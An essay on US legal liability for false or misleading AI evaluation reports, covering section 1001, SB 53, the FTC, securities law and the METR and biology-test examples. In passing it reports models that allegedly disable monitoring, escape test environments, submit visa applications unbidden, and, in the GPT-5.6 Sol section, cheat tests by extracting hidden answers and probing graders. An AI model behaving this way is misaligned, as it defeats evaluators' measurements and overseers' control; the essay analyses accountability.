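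Some improvement might have happened without the Act. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2005), in *Trends in Earnings Management and Informativeness of Earnings Announcements*, found that earnings manipulation rose steadily from 1987, increased sharply just before the Act, and then fell. The sharp increase was mainly in industries that were doing badly, where managers would have had less to hide once business recovered.

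*The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management*, a doctoral dissertation, attempted to isolate the effect of certification. It found that discretionary accruals usually changed significantly while companies were certifying under the SEC's 2002 order, but not afterwards. One of its methods did not show the change reliably. The pattern would fit companies taking more care while public attention was intense, and less once signing became routine.

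Voluntary certifications are even harder to interpret. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that chose to include a certification were less likely to inflate their earnings. Managers with honest accounts had less to lose by signing, so the certification may have revealed their honesty without causing it. If a few AI developers volunteered to sign their evaluation reports, readers might learn something about those developers, but they would learn little about how a legal duty to sign would affect the rest.

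### What would work for AI reports

The clauses about controls would be the easiest to apply to AI, because they do not require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is. An executive could certify that staff must report failed tests and containment breaches to a named person, and that someone had recently checked whether staff were doing so. If OpenAI's agents could disable monitoring, as California alleges, a rule like the fifth clause of section 302 would have required an executive to disclose this to an outside auditor, even if every published number was correct.

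Sub-certifications would also suit a system card, which has many contributors with different expertise. The person who ran a biology test could sign for the model version and settings and list any discarded runs. A more senior scientist could sign for the interpretation. The chief executive would still need to ask about the problems on those lists, as the case of the 27-year-old vice-president suggests.

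The promise that a report "fairly presents" the facts would be much weaker for AI. Accountants share detailed standards, under which WorldCom's payments were operating costs even though its managers classified them differently. AI evaluators have no comparable rules for how hard to push a model to show its full abilities, or for when a test is too easy to count. Two competent scientists could therefore sign opposite conclusions about the same results without either making a false certification.

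Accounting also has an established audit profession. Auditors need a licence, must be independent of the company, and can refuse to approve its accounts if managers withhold records. A government-backed regulator inspects the work of those who audit listed companies. At least once a year, therefore, a finance chief signs figures that trained outsiders have already examined. AI developers can choose their outside testers and decide how much access to give them. Readers of an AI evaluation report would have to rely more on the signature than readers of a company's accounts do, even though less independent checking would support it.

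Pay recovery would be hard to copy for a similar reason. Section 304 depends on a restatement, and accounting rules determine when an error is serious enough to require one. AI developers correct their system cards, as Anthropic's changelogs show, but there is no agreed standard for when a correction means the original report was unreliable. Until someone sets one, a company could describe almost any correction as minor and let its executives keep their bonuses.

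## When is a false statement to the US government a crime?

18 U.S.C. 1001, the false-statement law cited on FDA's Form 356h, also applies to AI developers when they report to a federal agency, although no federal law requires their executives to sign a safety submission. Under section 1001, an employee can go to prison for lying to the Commerce Department about a test result, but probably not for putting the same lie in a system card on the company's website.

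### The elements of section 1001

Under *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, it is a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in any matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. It is also a crime to use a document known to contain such a statement, or to conceal a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device".

Suppose a researcher at an AI company emails the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The researcher writes that a new model correctly answered 4 of 50 questions about producing a dangerous virus, when it actually answered 34 correctly.

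A prosecutor would first have to prove that the statement was false. This is easy if the statement gives a count and the company kept its logs. It would be much harder if the researcher had written that the model "poses little biological risk", because that is a judgment, and the prosecutor would probably need evidence that the researcher did not believe it.

The matter must also be within federal jurisdiction, which courts interpret broadly. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man whose wife had left him told the FBI that she had been kidnapped and told the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president. The Supreme Court held that section 1001 covered both lies because the two agencies had authority to investigate such reports. The researcher therefore could not avoid liability by arguing that the company had no duty to write to CAISI.

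A false statement can be a crime even if the speaker never deals with the government directly. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a defence contractor's employee who had lied on a security form. He gave the form to his employer, which sent it to the Defense Department. A tester who gave a manager invented scores for a report to CAISI could be liable on the same basis.

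The researcher must have known the number was wrong, so a copying mistake is not a crime. Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" means the speaker knew lying was unlawful. The falsehood must also be material, which roughly means capable of influencing what CAISI does. The difference between 4 and 34 correct answers would easily meet that test.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight in terrorism cases and a few others. General sentencing law normally limits the fine to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company, though the limit can be higher if the crime produced a large gain or loss. A company could therefore face a smaller maximum fine for lying to a federal agency than the $1 million penalty under SB 53. Unlike SB 53, section 1001 carries the threat of prison, but only for individuals.

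Prosecutors use section 1001 regularly. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, had counted 190 convictions for fiscal year 2026 by March. But no prosecutor is known to have used section 1001 to charge anyone over an AI safety submission.

### What a signature adds

Section 1001 covers unsworn and unsigned statements, including emails and remarks in meetings. A signature mainly helps the prosecutor prove who made the statement, which is hard when a report has many contributors. If the head of testing signed the report to CAISI, they adopted the false number as their own statement.

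A signature is also evidence that the signer saw the text, but it does not prove that the signer read page 140 or knew that the number there was wrong. Richard Scrushy's acquittal shows how much that difference matters. A more specific attestation makes knowledge easier to prove. If the head of testing signs the statement "I compared the scores in this report with the test logs" without ever having opened the logs, that statement is itself false, and the signer certainly knew it.

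Some signatures also expose the signer to a charge of perjury. The federal perjury law, 18 U.S.C. 1621, traditionally applied to statements made under oath, usually before a notary or another official. Under 28 U.S.C. 1746, a written statement has the same force as a sworn one if the signer dates it and declares it true "under penalty of perjury", but only where a federal law or rule requires or permits a sworn statement. So an executive who voluntarily added the phrase to a CAISI report might not be exposed to a perjury charge.

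Signing "under penalty of perjury" would add little to the signer's legal risk. Perjury has the same five-year maximum sentence as section 1001, and prosecutors generally cannot prove it with one uncorroborated witness, a restriction that does not apply to section 1001. The phrase may still make signers more careful, because most people know that perjury is a crime and few have heard of section 1001. Perjury would matter more in a state filing, such as the certification in the early draft of SB 1047, because section 1001 often does not apply there.

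### True statements that mislead

Suppose the researcher had instead told CAISI, truthfully, that the model "stayed inside its test environment in all 50 runs on the final configuration", but had left out 30 earlier runs in which it escaped. Two Supreme Court cases suggest that this kind of statement is hard to prosecute, although neither was about section 1001.

In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously decided that an answer cannot be perjury if it is literally true but misleading by implication, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was answering questions under oath about his company's bankruptcy when a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that "the company had an account there for about six months", and did not mention that he had also had a personal account for years.

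The Court reasoned that a lawyer can ask another question. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases* explains that the Court made the lawyer responsible for noticing an evasive answer and pressing the witness for the whole truth. This reasoning fits a CAISI official who can telephone the researcher and ask about earlier runs, but it fits a published system card badly because most readers cannot question the people who wrote it.

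*Thompson v. United States* (2025) concerned a different law, 18 U.S.C. 1014, which forbids false statements made to influence banks and certain federal bodies. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, borrowed $110,000 from a bank, then $20,000, and then $89,000. After the bank failed, he told the people collecting its debts that he had borrowed $110,000, which was true but left out the other $109,000.

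The Supreme Court held 9-0 that section 1014 does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. It did not decide whether Thompson's statements were true. Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements From False Statement Liability* notes that the Court left that question to the lower courts and that the decision could affect cases under similar criminal laws. A statement can be false in context even if each word is defensible. For example, "$110,000" is a false answer to a collector's question "how much did you borrow in total?" if the borrower took out more.

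Section 1001's ban on false statements has wording similar to section 1014's, and several appeals courts have allowed defendants charged under section 1001 to argue that their statements were literally true. But section 1001 also forbids "fraudulent" statements, a word section 1014 does not contain, so prosecutors could argue that section 1001 covers some deliberate half-truths. They could also use its separate ban on concealment. Modern Federal Jury Instructions' *False Statements (18 U.S.C. § 1001)* (2022) treats concealing a fact and making a false statement as alternative charges.

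Courts generally treat concealment as a crime only when the person had a legal duty to disclose the missing fact. David Safavian, a federal official, asked his agency's ethics staff whether he could join a lobbyist's golf trip to Scotland, and left out facts about the lobbyist's interest in the agency's property. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), an appeals court overturned his convictions for concealment because asking for advice had not obliged him to disclose everything relevant. A developer that volunteers a report to CAISI could similarly argue that it had no duty to disclose the 30 missing runs.

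It is unclear whether AI developers now have a federal duty to disclose incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then described disclosing such incidents as a national security obligation, according to Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Its statement did not specify a penalty. According to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force chose an official to design the reporting process a few days later, and the practices three federal agencies published the next day were voluntary. A press statement is a weak basis for a criminal duty, and a statute like the FRONTIER Act, or an official form with a question about earlier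 runs, would be much stronger.

### Which law covers which statement

A developer can make the same false claim about a model in several places, and a different law is likely to apply in each:

| Where the claim appears | Does section 1001 apply? | Most likely route | Knowledge standard on that route | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report to CAISI | Yes for a false statement; doubtful for an omission | Section 1001 | Knowing and wilful | The individual and the company |
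| Filing with California's Office of Emergency Services | Usually not | State law, mainly SB 53 | None stated; exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | The company |
| System card on a website | Probably not, unless someone also submits it to a federal agency | SB 53 and the FTC Act | For an FTC order, none | The company; under the FTC Act, sometimes executives too |
| Statement to investors | Yes in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); usually not in a private meeting | Securities law | Intent or recklessness for fraud; stricter for a registration statement | The company, the speaker and, for a registration statement, its signers |

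California's Office of Emergency Services can decide to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. A developer that chose this option might send its incident reports to a federal agency, which would bring them under section 1001.

The FTC Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It covers misleading omissions as well as false statements, so leaving out the 30 runs could be deceptive even though the sentence about the other 50 was true. The FTC does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive. It can also seek an order against an executive who took part in the deception or had the authority to stop it.

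The FTC can usually demand a civil penalty only if a company has broken an existing order or rule, or has ignored a formal notice that a practice is unlawful. A first misleading system card might therefore lead only to an order to stop, and the next one to a penalty. Legal 500's *FTC Staff Send Warning Letters To 25 Healthcare Plan Marketers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation.

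Securities law already requires something close to a personal attestation. A company's chief executive, its senior finance officers and most of its directors must sign a registration statement such as Anthropic's S-1. If the statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it takes effect, investors who lose money as a result can sue everyone who signed it. The company has almost no defence, but an individual signer can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the statement was true.

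When Anthropic updated its S-1 to say that it had met its threshold for faster AI research, it moved a claim about AI risk from a system card that nobody signs into a document that executives and directors must sign. But this rule protects investors, so someone harmed by a dangerous model could not sue under it, and a falsehood about biological risk would matter only if it affected the value of the shares.

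The SEC has not yet used its powers in this way. According to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026), the agency brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September. None of the three was about the safety of a model. Two concerned trading platforms that allegedly did not exist. In the third, the former chief executive of GenesisAI, a small start-up, agreed to pay a $50,000 civil penalty and other sums over alleged falsehoods about revenue, valuation and customer demand.

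### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. METR is also under investigation.

In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Each demand was 50 pages long, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). With both incident records and marketing materials, the FTC could compare what a company knew about its safeguards with what it told customers at the time. The agency has not said that it is doing this.

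On 26 October, the day Anthropic announced plans to sell shares, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. FTC investigators take such testimony under oath, so an executive who lied could be prosecuted for perjury even if the original system card broke no criminal law. The investigators could also ask follow-up questions, which the lawyer in Bronston's case did not do.

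By 4 November the FTC had not announced legal action against either company or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Opening an investigation does not amount to accusing either company of wrongdoing, and the agency is not known to have taken formal action since.

The Justice Department, which would bring any criminal case, announced a task force on 5 November to coordinate its criminal and civil work on AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that on 3 December the department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's AI compliance programme, emphasising monitoring and independent testing. The guidance creates no new crime, but it may encourage developers to check their reports internally, because prosecutors consider compliance programmes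 when they decide whether to charge a company.

### Mark Forkner and the Boeing 737 MAX

Even when a regulator has been misled and people have died, prosecutors can struggle to prove that an individual employee is guilty. Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, and his job included working with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided how much training pilots would need to fly it.

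Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The FAA group understood that MCAS would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing's engineers later extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off. The group did not know of the change when it published its training report in 2017, and it left MCAS out of the report at Boeing's request. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

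In November 2016, after noticing MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told either of them about the change. The exchange suggests that Forkner's earlier statements were honest mistakes, so the prosecution depended on what he did next. Prosecutors alleged that he deliberately kept the change from the FAA to save Boeing the cost of more demanding pilot training.

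Prosecutors charged Forkner with wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, rather than with an offense under section 1001. They alleged that he had cheated airlines that bought the aircraft. They also brought two charges of fraud involving aircraft parts, which the judge dismissed before the trial. Forkner's lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed about MCAS. In March 2022 a jury in Texas deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him of the four remaining charges.

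The jury gave no reasons, so the verdict does not show which part of the case failed. On a charge under section 1001, prosecutors would not have had to prove a scheme to take the airlines' money. But they would still have had to show that Forkner understood the change and knew he was deceiving the FAA, or that he had a duty to report it and concealed it by some trick or scheme.

Boeing had already settled its own case in January 2021, when it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged no other individual over the deception. The engineers who changed MCAS knew what it did but were not responsible for briefing the training group. The pilot who briefed the group said he had not been properly told about the change.

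A similar division could easily arise at an AI company. Suppose a policy employee tells CAISI that a model cannot browse the internet during tests, and the following week an engineer gives the model access without telling anyone outside the team. The statement was true when the employee made it, and the engineer never spoke to CAISI. If the engineer had to sign a sub-certification before each submission and report any later change, the employee would learn of the new access and could correct the statement. An employee who was told and still said nothing would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

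## When is a false statement about an evaluation result material, and what must the speaker know?

Liability for a false or misleading statement in an evaluation report usually depends on whether the falsehood was important enough to matter and on what the speaker knew. US courts have developed several tests for each, mostly in cases about mortgages, mergers and medical bills. No court is known to have applied those tests to an AI evaluation report or to have interpreted SB 53's ban on false statements, so any account of how the tests would apply to AI is an interpretation that a judge could reject. California's courts could also depart from federal cases about other statutes.

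### Three tests of materiality

The easiest test for a prosecutor to meet comes from criminal law. In the Supreme Court case *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the defendant bought rental houses, obtained inflated appraisals, sold the houses to friends or relatives with government-insured mortgages, and then bought them back. Twenty-nine of these deals ended in default, and prosecutors charged him under section 1001 with lying on the loan documents.

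A false statement is material under that law if it has "a natural tendency to influence" what the recipient decides, or at least could do so. The Department of Justice's *Materiality*, an archived manual for prosecutors, explains that the lie need not have changed the decision. In *Gaudin* the Court held that a jury must decide whether a statement was material. The jury has to establish what the defendant said and what decision the agency was trying to make, then judge whether the statement mattered to that decision.

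It can be hard to identify the decision that a false statement in an AI evaluation report could influence. Unlike a housing agency that decides whether to insure a mortgage, California does not decide whether a developer may release a model. The manual recommends proving materiality through witnesses, usually the officials who made the decision. A California official therefore could not testify that an approval depended on a false system card, but could point to smaller decisions, such as whether to open an investigation.

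Securities law uses a test based on what a reasonable reader would want to know. The Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) concerned National Industries' takeover of TSC. The two companies told TSC's shareholders that an investment bank considered the terms fair, partly because the shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market value of their shares. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The companies disclosed the warrants' market price of $5.25 but not the bank's valuation of about $3.50, which was lower because the deal would put many more warrants on the market.

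A shareholder who used the published prices would have calculated a 22% premium on TSC's common stock. With the bank's value for the warrants, the premium fell to 2%. The companies replied that TSC's share price had already risen on news of the deal, and that the premium over the earlier price was 14%. Each figure depended on an assumption that a reader might not notice.

Under the Court's test, a missing fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that reasonable shareholders would have thought it important to their vote. In other words, the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. It need not have changed how the shareholder voted. But it is not enough that a shareholder *might* have cared, because managers who feared being sued over trifles would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court left for trial whether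 the missing valuation was material.

The most demanding test comes from the False Claims Act, the law against cheating the government of money. The Supreme Court case *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) began with a suit by the mother and stepfather of a 17-year-old girl who had died after a seizure. Only one of the five professionals involved in her treatment at a Massachusetts clinic had the proper licence, and the clinic had billed Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, for her therapy without disclosing this.

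The Court accepted that such bills could be misleading half-truths, like a seller's statement that mentions two planned roads near a property but not a third that might run through it. But it called the standard for materiality "demanding", because materiality depends on the "likely or actual behavior" of whoever received the statement. If officials pay a bill despite knowing that the company broke a rule, that is very strong evidence that the rule was not material. The Court rejected the government's broader view, under which a health contractor that promised to use American-made staplers could be liable for billing without disclosing that it used foreign ones.

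According to SCOTUSblog, which covers the Supreme Court, the decision makes a fact material only if it would have changed the outcome. The Court's wording could be read as setting a slightly weaker test, since "likely" behaviour is harder to determine than an actual decision. The False Claims Act covers only claims on government money. It could apply to an evaluation report if a developer used the report to support a bill, for example under a federal contract that required truthful test results.

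Suppose an agency reads every evaluation report it receives but has never acted on one. A false score could still be material under *Gaudin*, because it was capable of influencing the agency. It could be material under *TSC* if a reasonable reader would have considered it important. Under *Escobar*, it would help the developer if officials had known about similar falsehoods and done nothing.

### What counts as knowing

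Speakers sometimes avoid learning the truth so that they can deny knowing it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court called this wilful blindness and treated it as equivalent to knowledge. A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its own product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. To be wilfully blind, a speaker must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

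An AI executive who suspected that a biology test was weak and told staff to keep the details out of all briefings would probably meet both conditions. An executive who never thought to ask would meet neither, so signers who are merely careless are not liable under this rule.

A speaker may also claim that the rule or term was ambiguous. In the Supreme Court case *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes, and they reported full retail prices even though they ran discount programmes for many customers. There was evidence that they believed they should have reported the discounted prices and that they tried to hide them. A lower court ruled for the pharmacies because someone could reasonably have read "usual and customary" the way they claimed to.

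The Supreme Court unanimously held that whether a defendant acted "knowingly" under the False Claims Act depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act’s Knowledge Requirement* (2023) explains that the Court rejected the idea that a reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule makes it impossible to act knowingly. The Act's definition covers people who know a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or submit it despite being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false.

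The same reasoning could have mattered in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous". If a court applied the SuperValu approach, the ambiguity would help a company only if its staff had honestly believed that the framework did not require the extra safeguards. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's staff disbelieved the company's reading.

A separate rule applies to opinions. Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug makers, and investors sued. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But it can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about how they formed it, and those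 facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume.

Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" would normally assume that the company had asked a lawyer. If it had not, the statement could mislead them even though the company sincerely believed it. The Court did not require companies to disclose every doubt, so a company could normally omit one junior lawyer's objection to a practice that six senior lawyers had approved.

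*Omnicare* is probably the most useful of these cases for AI, because the most important claims in an evaluation report are judgments. A developer that writes "we believe the model is below our threshold" implies that someone competent tested it properly. The decision interprets the law on registration statements, so it would apply directly to a judgment about AI risk in a document like Anthropic's S-1, but it would only be a persuasive comparison for a system card.

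### Applying the tests to SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines twelve terms, including "property", but not "materially". The most natural reading is that a false statement must matter to the people who rely on it. According to the Act's opening findings, reporting should give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, so the people relying on a statement could include officials, customers and ordinary residents. That would make the test similar to the one in *TSC*. In *Engalla v. Permanente Medical Group* (1997), a fraud dispute over a health plan's arbitration system, California's Supreme Court also asked whether a reasonable person would attach importance to a misstatement.

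A developer could instead argue that a "materially false" statement is one that is far from the truth, because elsewhere the Act often uses "material" to mean large, as in "materially increased catastrophic risk". Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% on a test, and the developer reports a score of 59% when the true score is 61%. The error is small, but it decides whether the model needs the safeguards, so it would be material if the test is importance, but perhaps not if the test is size. The importance reading seems stronger, because otherwise developers could misreport the scores closest to a threshold, where accuracy matters most.

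A test based on how officials actually behave, as in *Escobar*, would be hard to apply in California for now. The state is not known to have penalised anyone under the ban, so there is no record of which falsehoods officials act on and which they ignore.

SB 53's good-faith exception is stricter than the knowledge rules in the federal cases because it requires a statement to be both honest and reasonable. In *SuperValu*, an honest belief would have been a defence even if it was unreasonable, although an unreasonable belief is harder to prove honest. SB 53 does not protect an honest but unreasonable statement, or a reasonable-sounding one that the developer did not believe.

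The exception does not specify who has to prove good faith, or whether "reasonable" means reasonable to an ordinary person or to an expert in testing AI. An expert standard would probably be stricter, since a layperson might accept a test that a specialist would know was too weak.

### Applying the tests to the FRONTIER Act

The ban on false statements in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, does not contain the word "material". In *U.S. v. Wells* (1997), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors do not have to prove materiality under section 1014, the law on false statements to banks, which also lacks the word. Courts do read materiality into some laws that omit it, and a Department of Justice brief notes that the Supreme Court did so for mail, wire and bank fraud because the traditional idea of fraud includes it. But the FRONTIER Act forbids "inaccurate" statements and false impressions and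 does not mention fraud, so a court would probably follow *Wells* and not require proof of materiality.

The bill does not define "knowingly" either. The False Claims Act expressly includes recklessness in its definition, so a court might conclude that Congress meant to exclude it here. Wilful blindness would probably still count, since courts often treat it as a form of knowledge.

The two laws would therefore treat several kinds of speaker differently. The table assumes that the statement was false, important, and made in a transparency report about catastrophic risk:

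| What the developer believed | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the statement after reasonable checks | Protected | No violation |
| Believed it, but without a reasonable basis | Violation | No violation |
| Was aware of a serious risk that it was false, and published anyway | Violation | Probably no violation |
| Thought it was probably false, and deliberately avoided checking | Violation | Probably a violation |
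| Knew it was false | Violation | Violation |

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how hard it can be to report a result honestly in one number. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. A model with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not measure how long a model can keep running.

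GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that METR would use to grade it. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
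|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

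Suppose a developer in OpenAI's position wanted to publish one figure in a system card's section on whether the model could carry out dangerous work without supervision. The 71-hour figure would be a poor choice, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure counts cheating as success and is beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. That leaves 11.3 hours, which has the advantage of coming from METR's standard method.

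"METR measured a time horizon of 11.3 hours" would be misleading without any explanation, because METR considered none of its estimates robust. The developer would need to say so, and to add that METR had counted cheating as failure, that the interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, and that counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. If there was room for only one sentence, "METR could not obtain a reliable time horizon because the model cheated" would be more accurate than any of these numbers.

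If the developer sent CAISI the figure without those caveats while CAISI was deciding whether to run more tests, the omission could easily influence that decision. That would make it material under *Gaudin*, although a prosecutor would still have to show that the statement was false as well as misleading.

Under *TSC*, the developer could argue that METR had already published all three figures, so the caveats were part of the total mix. This argument has some force for experts who follow METR's work, but it is weaker for other readers. In *TSC*, the Court excused the omission of some details about National's influence partly because the same document prominently disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC and had chosen half its directors. A reader of a system card should not have to search another organisation's website to learn that the number is unreliable.

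The developer's argument would be strongest under *Escobar*. METR had all three estimates and still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If a government official would have reached the same conclusion with or without the caveats, omitting them might not have affected the official's behaviour, though it might still have affected a customer's.

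OpenAI would struggle to deny that it knew about the caveats, because its communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before publication and presumably read the warning. METR said it understood this review to be about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions because of it. A system card's author could still be unaware of the warning. Under *Global-Tech*, that author would be wilfully blind only if they thought the figure was probably unreliable and deliberately avoided opening METR's report.

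Under *SuperValu*, the test would be what the author believed when publishing the figure. An author who thought 11.3 hours was far too low could not defend the figure by pointing out that someone else might reasonably have preferred the standard method. If the author instead wrote "we believe the time horizon is about 11 hours", *Omnicare* would be relevant, because readers would assume the company based its belief on a measurement the tester trusted.

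SB 53 would apply if the figure was part of a statement about catastrophic risk, but probably not if it appeared in an advertisement for a coding tool. In a statement about catastrophic risk, the figure without METR's warning would be misleading and probably material. Choosing METR's standard method would be reasonable, but omitting the warning would be hard to defend as reasonable, even if the author meant well. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to prove that the developer knew it was giving a false impression.

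### A hypothetical biology test

In a hypothetical example, a developer's framework requires strong safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 60% of a set of expert questions about viruses. The developer tests a new model on 150 questions and reports, "The model scored 41%, and we judge it to be below our threshold."

The report omits how the staff ran the test. They asked each question once, using the version of the model that the public would get. The model refused to answer 50 of the 150 questions, and the staff counted each refusal as a wrong answer. It answered 62 of the other 100 correctly, which is 41% of all the questions but 62% of those it answered. The staff did not use a version without safeguards, try different prompts or let the model search scientific papers. Testers call such efforts to draw out everything a model can do elicitation.

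The 41% figure is accurate, but readers will take "below our threshold" as a claim about what the model can do. The test mainly measured whether the model would comply when asked once, and a determined user might get past its refusals.

The omission would probably be material under *Gaudin* if the developer sent the report to an agency that was deciding whether to test the model itself. The closest comparison is *TSC*, where a favourable expert conclusion also appeared without an assumption that might have changed how readers understood it. The Court left materiality for trial, and a judge might well do the same here. Much would depend on what else the developer had published, since an expert could work out the problem if the next paragraph of the report explained that the staff had counted 50 refusals as wrong answers.

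*Escobar* would require evidence of how officials treat such reports. If an agency usually asked for a new test when it learned that elicitation had been weak, the omission would look material. If it regularly accepted tests it knew were weak, the developer could argue that the omission made no difference to the agency.

The developer's liability would then depend on what the head of testing knew and believed:

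- If she knew that the model could answer most of the questions and still approved the sentence, she misled readers knowingly.
- If she thought a better test would probably cross the threshold and cancelled it to avoid finding out, she was wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*.
- If she was aware of a serious risk that the result was too low but published it to meet a deadline, she was reckless, which is enough under the False Claims Act.
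- If she sincerely thought one attempt per question was a fair test, she did not know that the report was misleading.

In the last case, *Omnicare* suggests that the report could still mislead. "We judge it to be below our threshold" implies that the staff had a proper basis for the judgment, much as saying you believe a contract is lawful implies that someone asked a lawyer. The result would probably be the same under SB 53, since the head of testing was honest but her statement was arguably unreasonable. The FRONTIER Act would not punish the developer for the statement.

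The developer's best defence under SB 53 would be that experts disagree about how much elicitation is enough. If most other developers also asked each question once, a court might find the judgment reasonable. Failing to disclose that refusals were counted as wrong answers would be harder to excuse, because one sentence would have disclosed it. SB 53 allows a developer to publish a summary of its assessment, so it does not have to list every prompt. The Court's warning in *TSC* about trivial information also supports leaving most settings out. A sensible compromise would be to disclose any choice that could have moved the result across the threshold.

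### When no single employee knows the whole

A statement can also create a false impression when no one person knows all the facts that would reveal it. In the hypothetical, suppose one tester knows about the 50 refusals but has never read the framework. A policy writer knows the threshold is supposed to measure the model's full ability but sees only the final score. A security researcher knows how to get past the refusals but has not seen the report. Each acts honestly, and nobody knows that the published sentence is misleading, which leaves the question of whether the company knows.

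In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court helped prosecutors by approving a jury instruction that a bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank did not report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction.

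The court reasoned that large companies that divide up their work should not escape liability just because their knowledge is divided too. This argument seems strong for AI developers, whose system cards can have dozens of contributors. But adding up harmless pieces of knowledge was not enough on its own. The jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, and the court pointed to evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report.

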